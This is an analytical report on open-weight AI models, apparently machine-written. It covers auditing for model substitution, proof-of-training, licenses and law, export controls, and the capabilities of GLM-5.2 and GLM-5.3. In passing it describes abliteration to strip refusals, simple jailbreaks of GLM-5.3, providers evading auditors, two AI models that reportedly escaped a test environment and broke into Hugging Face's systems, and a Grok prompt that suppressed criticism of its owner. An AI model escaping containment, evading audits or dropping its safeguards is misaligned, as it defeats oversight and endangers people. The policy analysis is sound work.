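In 13 of 16 simulated cases, 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in total gave the method at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a service that substituted another model for 10 percent of its answers. But when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with everyday settings, the method never caught a 10 percent substitution and caught a 25 percent substitution only 7 percent of the time. Rounding is also hard to detect from text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to distinguish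 the answers of four models from those of their rounded versions, but the programs did no better than guessing.

Providers can also try to recognize the auditor. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a provider who knows all the test questions can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Auditors can respond by keeping their questions secret and replacing them often, as Fang and colleagues' method allows.

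An auditor can check a system much more precisely if the provider cooperates by using the same seed as the auditor, which is the starting number a computer uses to make its random choices. An honest service then has to produce nearly the same tokens as the auditor's own copy of the model. In *DiFR* (2025), comparing the tokens reliably detected weights rounded to 4 bits within 300 tokens, without adding overhead for the provider.

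A welfare model is easier to check if it always gives the same score for the same data. An auditor can use the published weights to recalculate the scores in real cases, and one unexplained mismatch is enough to show a problem. If the office secretly used another rule that changed 1 percent of scores, an auditor who checked 300 randomly chosen cases would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. The auditor would need access to private records, but applicants who received their own data and score could each check their own case.

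### Proving that the weights came from the published training

Even if a service runs the signed weights, the developer may not have produced them from the published code and data. The most direct test is to repeat the training using the same data order, software and random seed, then compare hashes of the weights.

The arithmetic also has to be identical, which is hard to ensure. Computers round after each step, so the order of a sum can change the result. In a common number format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Processors split large sums differently depending on the hardware and workload. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to the same question in 1,000 tries, even with random choice turned off. In training, each step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can build up. Developers can make training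 exactly repeatable by fixing the order of operations, but this usually makes it somewhat slower.

Repeating the training also costs about as much as the original run. At $3 per processor-hour, it would cost about $47,000 for one *Deep Ignorance* model (about 2.3 × 10²² operations) and about $76 million for a model with 405 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Proof-of-training methods reduce this cost by checking samples. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes their hashes. An auditor then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved version to the next and compares the results. If there are 1,000 intervals, repeating ten costs about 1 percent of the full amount, or $470 for a *Deep Ignorance* model.

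Sampling is good at exposing a largely invented training history. If a developer faked half of the intervals, ten random checks would miss all of them only about one time in a thousand. But if the developer tampered with just one interval out of a thousand, ten checks would find it only 1 percent of the time. This is a serious weakness, because a little fine-tuning can insert a backdoor. If the training isn't exactly repeatable, the auditor must also accept small differences, and a dishonest developer could hide changes among them.

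Zero-knowledge proofs, which Kroll and colleagues wanted agencies to use for individual decisions, could in principle cover every step of training without revealing the data, which would suit a city that can't publish its residents' records. Cai and colleagues note that for large language models, even proving which model gave a single answer adds substantial overhead, and they consider secure hardware more efficient. Training takes vastly more computation than a single answer. If a proof took a thousand times as much computing as the training itself, proving the training of a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost $47 million, compared with $47,000 for the training alone.

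Auditors could most easily try repeated training and sampling on fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, publishes the training data, code and many intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so auditors can choose which stretches of training to repeat. The Swiss Apertus models are another option, but readers must fetch some of the training documents from the original providers. If even one of those documents has changed since the training, the new weights may not match the published ones. With published hashes of the documents, auditors could at least tell which ones had changed.

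## Licenses and laws that restrict modification, and how far they are obeyed

Signing, attestation and repeated training protect the official copy of a model. Developers who have no reliable technical way to prevent changes to downloaded copies can still turn to the law, either by attaching license terms to the weights or by relying on statutes.

### What the licenses allow

All the main model licenses let people alter the model. They differ in what they ask of someone who shares the altered copy.

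| License | May people alter their copy? | Duties of someone who shares an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes | Keep the copyright notice and license text |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | The same, and mark the changed files |
| OpenRAIL family | Yes | Pass on a list of forbidden uses |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | Begin the new model's name with "Llama" and follow Meta's use policy |
| Gemma terms, before Gemma 4 | Yes | Pass on the forbidden uses and the agreement, and mark the changed files |
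| Creative Commons NoDerivatives 4.0 | Yes, in private | Sharing is forbidden |

The MIT license grants the right to "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" the work. Neither it nor the Apache license limits what an altered version may do, so both allow users to remove a model's safeguards.

Open and Responsible AI Licenses (OpenRAIL) restrict how a model may be used rather than whether it may be changed. One forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), such terms covered 1 percent of the licensed models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, in September 2022 and 24 percent in January 2024.

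Meta's Llama 2 license prohibited using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model". Llama 3.1 dropped that ban and added the naming rule. Unlike most use policies, Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids deliberately removing safety measures.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* required people who shared altered models to include Google's restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreements. Google has since dropped this approach for its main open models. *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new generation would use the Apache license, though Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* still require people to pass on restrictions.

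Developers who want to forbid others from sharing altered copies of a model can use a NoDerivatives license from Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes standard licenses. The current version of these licenses still lets people alter their own copies. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that only 1,408 (about 0.2 percent) of the 605,367 models with a license label had a NoDerivatives license.

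### Whether the terms bind anyone

A license is permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid, and for software that law is usually copyright. In 2008 a US appeals court held that the terms of an open source license can be copyright conditions, so a person who breaks them infringes the copyright. A license can be enforced this way only if copyright protects the thing being licensed.

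The computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. Their 2024 paper, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, begins with the rule that a protected work needs a human author. The US Copyright Office refuses to register an image that a computer made from a short prompt, because the prompt is like an instruction to a commissioned artist and the computer determines how it is carried out. Similarly, developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely a recipe for a calculation.

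Copyright protects compiled software, which, like model weights, is a long string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley argue that the two differ because a compiler translates code written by a programmer, while nobody wrote a text that was translated into the weights.

They consider two other grounds for claiming copyright. The code that runs the model is probably protected, but users can easily replace it with other software. A developer could also argue that the weights contain protected training data, but developers rarely own that data, and authors are making the same argument in lawsuits against AI companies.

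A contract doesn't depend on copyright. People who download Llama from Meta's official page must first click to accept the terms, and US courts usually treat that as a contract, but it binds only the person who clicked. Others often upload the same models elsewhere with the terms altered or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms.

Federal copyright law can also override a contract that creates rights similar to copyright where Congress granted none. US courts disagree about when this happens. An influential 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, let a seller enforce such a contract. In 2022 another appeals court ruled against Genius, a website that had used its terms of service to object when Google copied its transcriptions of song lyrics, to which Genius didn't own the copyright. Two years later a California judge rejected a similar claim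 by the social network X against a company that collected public posts, and wrote that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system".

Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be least willing to enforce bans on building competing models, and think a few narrow terms on responsible use might survive. They also doubt that developers could use the laws against hacking or breaking digital locks. A person who fine-tunes away a safeguard already has lawful access to the whole model, and the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting around safeguards in this way doesn't count as breaking an access control.

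Their argument is strong when applied to people who got the weights secondhand, but weaker for a company that accepted the terms directly and has assets to lose. It mainly concerns US law, though they cite scholars who raise similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. They would rather have legislators prohibit harmful uses than leave companies to write the rules.

### Enforcement so far

Developers have hardly tested these questions. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright notices to have unofficial copies of its first Llama model taken down, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear breaches. The license of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, forbids uses that harass or exploit people, yet many people have used such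 models to make sexual images of others without their consent. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, sued websites offering such images under California's law on unfair business practices.

*Beyond the Binary* cites another apparent breach, the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibit.

Websites that host models have had more success because they control their own servers. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed two models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, and its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's license. Hugging Face could remove the models without going to court, but only from its own site.

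### How often the terms disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues studied what happens to license terms when programmers build models into their software. They collected data on 1.6 million models up to April 2025 and selected 9,112 popular ones. Then they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python files that named these models. They analyzed each file's structure to confirm that the program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 projects. They used a scanner to identify the licenses in each project and a table of rules to decide whether the project's license was compatible with the model's.

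Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5 percent) involved a license violation. In about 97 percent of these violations, a permissive license had replaced a stricter one. Only 0.4 percent of projects kept the terms of licenses written specifically for AI models, the lowest rate for any type of license. For copyleft licenses, which require people to share their changes under the same terms, the rate was 25.3 percent.

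The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on the table of rules used; two older tables gave rates of 1.1 and 3.2 percent for the same stage. Jewitt, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their own table's rules for AI-specific licenses, which usually require programmers to include the original terms even if their own code has another license. However, a program may contain only the model's name and fetch the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. Its author isn't distributing the model, so a permissive license on the program might not break any terms. The 35.5 percent is better read as the share of projects whose labels conflict with the model's license than as a rate of proven violations.

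In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared the licenses of 320,065 pairs of a model and another derived from it, and found that the license changed in 15 percent, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from company licenses, such as Gemma's and Llama's, to permissive or copyleft ones. Gemma's license was most often replaced with Apache or MIT. The 15 percent figure understates how often restrictive terms are dropped, because many of the original models had permissive licenses with few restrictions to drop.

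Even the simplest license conditions are widely ignored. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labeled with MIT, Apache or a similar license. Of these, 95.8 percent lacked the full license text, which the licenses require anyone who redistributes the work to include. When a model came with complete notices, only 5.75 percent of the applications built on it kept those notices. Large companies make the same mistake. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, the user namton1727 pointed out that one of Google's Gemma 4 repositories had the Apache label but no license file.

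Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues warn that if the license text is missing, users may have no valid permission and ordinary copyright would apply. If Henderson and Lemley are right about weights, people who copy only the weights never needed that permission, so the missing text makes little difference to them. The legal doubt that weakens a ban on changes would therefore also protect people who were careless with a permissive license.

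All three studies measured labels and files, so they can't show how many people used a model for a forbidden purpose or removed its safeguards. Someone can do either while keeping every notice in place.

### The EU's exemption for open models

In the EU, a developer who lets everyone read a model but only authorized people change it does not qualify for an exemption from documentation requirements. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt if they publish the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source license, which must let people use, modify and distribute the model.

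Developers who qualify for the exemption must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also exclude licenses that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licenses do this by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

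The Act places most duties on a model's provider, normally its developer. Under the same guidelines, someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the altered version if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model with 405 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost roughly $25 million at $3 per processor-hour. Removing safeguards can cost less than $100, so the rule covers companies that retrain a large model extensively but almost nobody who removes its safeguards.

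Using computing power to decide which changes are regulated was a reasonable way to spare small businesses and researchers from rules meant for large developers, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. The EU's voluntary code of practice puts more weight on what developers do before release. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the code recommends the same basic safety measures for open and closed models. It encourages developers of open models to build in safeguards and warn users about the risks.

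The Act treats the city's benefit model differently because AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits counts as high-risk. Publishing such a system under an open source license doesn't exempt it. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, however little computing power the change takes. A change is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. These rules should be easier to enforce than rules about downloaded copies, because a known office runs the system and is responsible for it.

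### Why the US review leaves out open models

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, restricts modification of AI systems. It requires developers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content. When they license a system to others, the contract must require the licensee to keep the labeling function. A developer who learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The statute itself imposes that last duty, so it doesn't depend entirely on the contract. But the developer first has to find out who made the change, and someone who got the weights from another user may not be a licensee at all.

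In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for the most capable models. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that little was known about the program but that it apparently excluded open-weight models. After some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models, the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against the idea. MacCarthy agrees that banning all open models would be a mistake but thinks the campaign went too far by securing an exemption from review. Meta, for example, planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after releasing version 1.1 as a closed model, and he sees no reason to test the newer version less rigorously.

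Supporters of the exemption argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their answers. But a company that runs a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or cut off a customer, which the publisher of an open model can't do. A better argument for reviewing open models is that a review before publication is the last chance to withhold a dangerous one. Reviewers would need to test the model with its safeguards removed, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-OSS.

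### What export controls can reach

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders. They can also cover transfers to foreign people inside the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule covering advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. The rule excluded models whose weights were public, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

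In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreigners access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without an export license. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the order was the first US use of export controls on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

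The order worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models on servers under its control. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license and advertised that businesses anywhere could download and run it on their own hardware. The US government had no comparable way to shut off that model. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that export controls on open models would probably be "porous and ineffective" and could hold back innovation and American influence.

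Khawam holds that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy suggests sites such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out the computers to run them. He says US law can reach both. He accepts that a ban would not stop everyone, but compares it to gun bans, which governments enforce even though some people break them. Facilities and customers outside US jurisdiction are harder to reach, so he wants the United States to seek China's cooperation.

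Enforcement through hosting websites and cloud companies works better for large models than for small ones. Many people who want to run a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have to rent processors, whereas people can share a small model directly and run it at home without using either. A ban enforced by these companies would also be much broader than a ban on modification. They can block a model's name or its known files, but they can't easily tell whether a customer who rents processors is fine-tuning the model for medical research or to remove its safeguards.

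## What has happened to models already released

People have been downloading, altering and sharing open-weight models for several years, often ignoring the license. Their experience is useful evidence about open release, but it is incomplete because nobody monitors models that run on private computers.

### Uses that required the weights

*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) cites figures showing that use of these models on Hugging Face has grown exponentially. The many pairs of original and derived models in the license study by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg suggest that much of this use involves modification.

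People download models partly to keep data private. A benefits office could use a language model on its own computers to summarize applicants' files, without sending the files to an AI company. Downloading a model also lets users decide when to change versions. A company that runs a closed model can alter or retire it at any time, which is a problem for anyone who has built a service on it or needs to repeat an experiment.

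Some research requires the weights, including most experiments on tamper resistance. Having the weights also makes outside testing more reliable. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could neither see the questions nor give the testers a specially prepared version.

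Open models are often cheaper too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the costs of open and closed models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Attackers as well as defenders would save money by using the open models.

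In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in to its systems by two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. According to Brookings, a US think tank, Hugging Face's staff first asked the closed models Claude Opus and Fable for help, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the staff used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Developers of closed models can approve security teams for fuller access in advance, but a team that hasn't applied before a break-in may not have time to wait for approval.

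Outsiders have also removed political censorship from released models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese developers build some political discipline into the weights. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors, and published the result as R1 1776. If DeepSeek had been able to lock its weights, it could have kept the censorship in place.

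### Altered models and abuse imagery

People use similar methods to remove safeguards. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "uncensored" and "abliterated". To abliterate a model, someone finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it.

Seven thousand is about 2 percent of the pairs in the license study, although the two counts used different methods. The figure doesn't measure how many people use the altered models or what they use them for. Some users may want help with violent fiction or with testing their own networks.

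Removing safeguards is also getting easier. It used to take time and deep expertise, but WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in 2026 that it had become far more accessible and popular within months. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to publish more open models but concedes, citing the Financial Times, that users can often remove the guardrails easily.

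The best-documented harm is sexual imagery of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, has observed that offenders prefer open models for making them. Casper explains that these models run offline on the offender's own device, where others have little chance to moderate or detect the content. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani told Tech Brew (2024) that the images also burden the police, who have to work out which ones show real children who need rescuing, and whose capacity doesn't grow with the number of images.

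A license that banned modification would hardly have deterred people who modified released models to make sexual images of children, since they were already committing a serious crime. A developer has more influence before release, for example by not training a model on both sexual images and images of children.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The harm an altered model can do depends on its abilities. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and the best have always been closed models. It measures how far open models lag behind by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases.

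AISI used two kinds of test. The first has 70 short tasks, and each model gets five attempts at each. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically do 18, while 8 need an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

The second kind is a long attack on a simulated network. One of these networks has about 20 computers, and a complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

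The four-month figure has better support, because AISI has many more short tasks than simulated networks. The networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

A gap in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Both were well ahead of GLM-5.2 in CAISI's scores.

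| Test, score in percent | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for progress toward a working attack. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which matches AISI's results on short tasks. It judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

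Two security companies rated GLM-5.2 more highly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Graphistry and Semgrep found that it matched leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Both results could be right if GLM-5.2 was better at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't state a criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did. CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because its tests used only prompts and didn't change the weights.

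### GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came much closer to the leading closed models. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios, Z.ai had trained the model to do this by having it practice in controlled environments.

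During the delay, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies among those who had already tested it with Z.ai. The testers found 2,436 flaws in widely used software. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI as saying he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

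Z.ai told reporters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the released weights.

The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public by early September. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the license requires the very largest companies to ask permission for certain uses, so it doesn't count as open source, but it works like the MIT license for everyone else. Z.ai had already acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

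On September 29 Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations since April because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026) summarizes the results in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.2 had scored zero on the second test.

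An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, which is trivial for a criminal group.

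Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Testers with less at stake also found the model unusually capable. On September 17, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, the security company Irregular tested the released weights on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

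Irregular also found a reason to distrust some test scores. When GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that testers had planted in open source code, it often recalled the original code from its training, and this contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparison, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Memorization can't easily explain the browser attack, because nobody had planted those bugs.

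### What a delay can achieve

Before release, a developer can still keep the weights private if partners report that the model is more dangerous than expected. Partners can also warn software makers about the flaws they find. After release, the developer can't do much beyond publishing advice.

Two weeks gives defenders little extra time to prepare. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Two more weeks would add only about 7 to 12 percent to a gap of four to seven months. Software makers can fix the flaws that partners report, but attackers can then use the released model to look for others.

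The released version's safeguards were also weak despite the delay. Fasano and colleagues could bypass them with simple techniques, so Z.ai had not made the model resist even hostile prompts, let alone changes to its weights, which are harder to defend against.

A developer could make release depend on results instead of a date. Many experts favor staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as its safety is assured, according to an October MIT Technology Review article summarized in the news service Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Under such a rule, weak safeguards would have extended Z.ai's delay. But a developer who waits for safeguards that survive retraining might wait indefinitely, since no method has yet withstood all attacks. A more realistic condition for release is that the model, with its safeguards removed, adds little to what attackers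 can already do.

OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The restriction is a lasting one, but the companies can tighten or loosen it at any time because they still hold the weights.

### Marginal risk

Attackers already have search engines, hacking tools and older models, so the fact that they can misuse a new model doesn't show that its release made matters worse. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk:

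marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by the risk they add. An assessor first asks how much of a given threat exists without open models and how well current defenses handle it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the threat and asks how easily people could defend against the added threat.

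This reasoning weakened early claims about biological weapons. Princeton Engineering (2024) describes a paper in which MIT researchers warned that AI could increase the danger. But the information they got from open models was already on the internet, some of it on Wikipedia. In a later RAND study, people who planned an attack with AI models did no better than people with only the internet. Those results concern the models of that time, so they don't show that a much more capable model is safe.

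For abuse imagery, the marginal risk of open models is high. A company that runs an image generator can block requests and report users, but offenders can avoid both by using an open model. The 7,000 models without safeguards look less alarming by this standard, because each adds almost no risk if a similarly capable model without safeguards is already available. The risk rises mainly when someone removes the safeguards from a more capable model.

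GLM-5.3 was such a model. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks did not get past the safeguards on the best closed models, so a more realistic alternative for many attackers was an older open model such as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks. The tests therefore suggest a real marginal risk, though they don't show how much harm has followed.

So far there is little public evidence of such harm. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model more than a month after its release. Lambert considers this a point against banning open models. However, Axios reported in August, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents at work in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

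Lambert's observation counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but one month is a short time, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for misuse, but a developer has no such records for a model that people download and run themselves. Serious misuse of GLM-5.3 could therefore go a long time without being traced to it.

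Using marginal risk to decide on releases also has a weakness, because each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release made attackers 5 percent more effective than the last, each developer could truthfully report a small increase, yet attackers would be about twice as effective after 14 releases. OpenAI used this kind of shifting baseline when it compared GPT-OSS with DeepSeek R1. Such comparisons should also include a fixed baseline, for example what attackers could do before any open model had the relevant ability.

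The same standard applies to benefits. If a cheap closed service could do the same job, the release deserves credit only for what the weights add, such as privacy or the freedom to retrain. The Hugging Face investigation counts as a benefit by this standard because the staff tried closed models first.

### Concentrated power and irreversible misuse

Supporters of open release worry about who will control AI. MIT Technology Review cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. If a few companies hold all the best models, they can set prices, decide which uses to allow, and withdraw access from a customer or a whole country. The US export order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that users can lose access overnight.

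Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, makes a similar argument about national independence. In July 2026 he shared an open letter in which 35 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, warned the US government against restricting open models too heavily. He wrote that open models strengthen security, speed up innovation and "enable sovereignty", according to Tech Policy Press. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* extends the argument to activists who oppose authoritarian governments and can't rely on a company to keep serving them.

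Nvidia sells the processors that run open models, so it has a commercial interest too. Webster points out that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so most people must still rent access even when the weights are open. But they can choose among competing hosts, and no single company can take the model away from all of them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favors more caution, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman also issued a warning in August. The best argument on their side is that a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model after publishing it, whereas one who withholds a safe model can publish it a month later and lose a month's benefits. A dangerous model could also harm people who had no say in its release.

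AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that almost any restriction could be justified by imagining a bad enough outcome. It would permit open models by default and restrict one only if well-supported evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. This is a sensible standard for harms that build up slowly enough to measure. It works less well for hacking ability, because the most convincing evidence would be a wave of attacks after the model had been released.

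The benefit of one developer's restraint depends largely on whether attackers could get the same ability elsewhere. If rivals publish a similar model a few months later, holding back delays attackers by only those months. Hedlin argues that a US ban would leave mainly Chinese models, which people everywhere could still download. Hedlin would rather have the US government pay for safer open models and seek safety standards that both countries accept.

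China's position is less settled than its many open releases suggest. Webster writes that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights and evidently didn't consider the risk from GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 unacceptable. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source development but also for security and control. Webster thinks a growing threat of attacks on China's own interests could lead the government to impose restrictions.

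A ban on modification would not settle the disagreement over whether to publish the weights of the most capable models. Supporters of publication would lose much of what they value, including the freedom to retrain a censored model, and attackers who had the weights could ignore the ban.

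## Incidents in which official AI systems were changed without permission

Permissions, review and signatures are supposed to keep unauthorized changes out of an official copy. They have failed several times, usually because someone misused access that the system accepted as legitimate.

### Grok in February and May 2025

The best-known changes to a running chatbot were made to Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. In February 2025, an instruction in Grok's system prompt made it ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Evidently, one person could change the official prompt without anyone else's approval.

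Users found the instruction because Grok would reveal its prompt. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company asked Grok to do.

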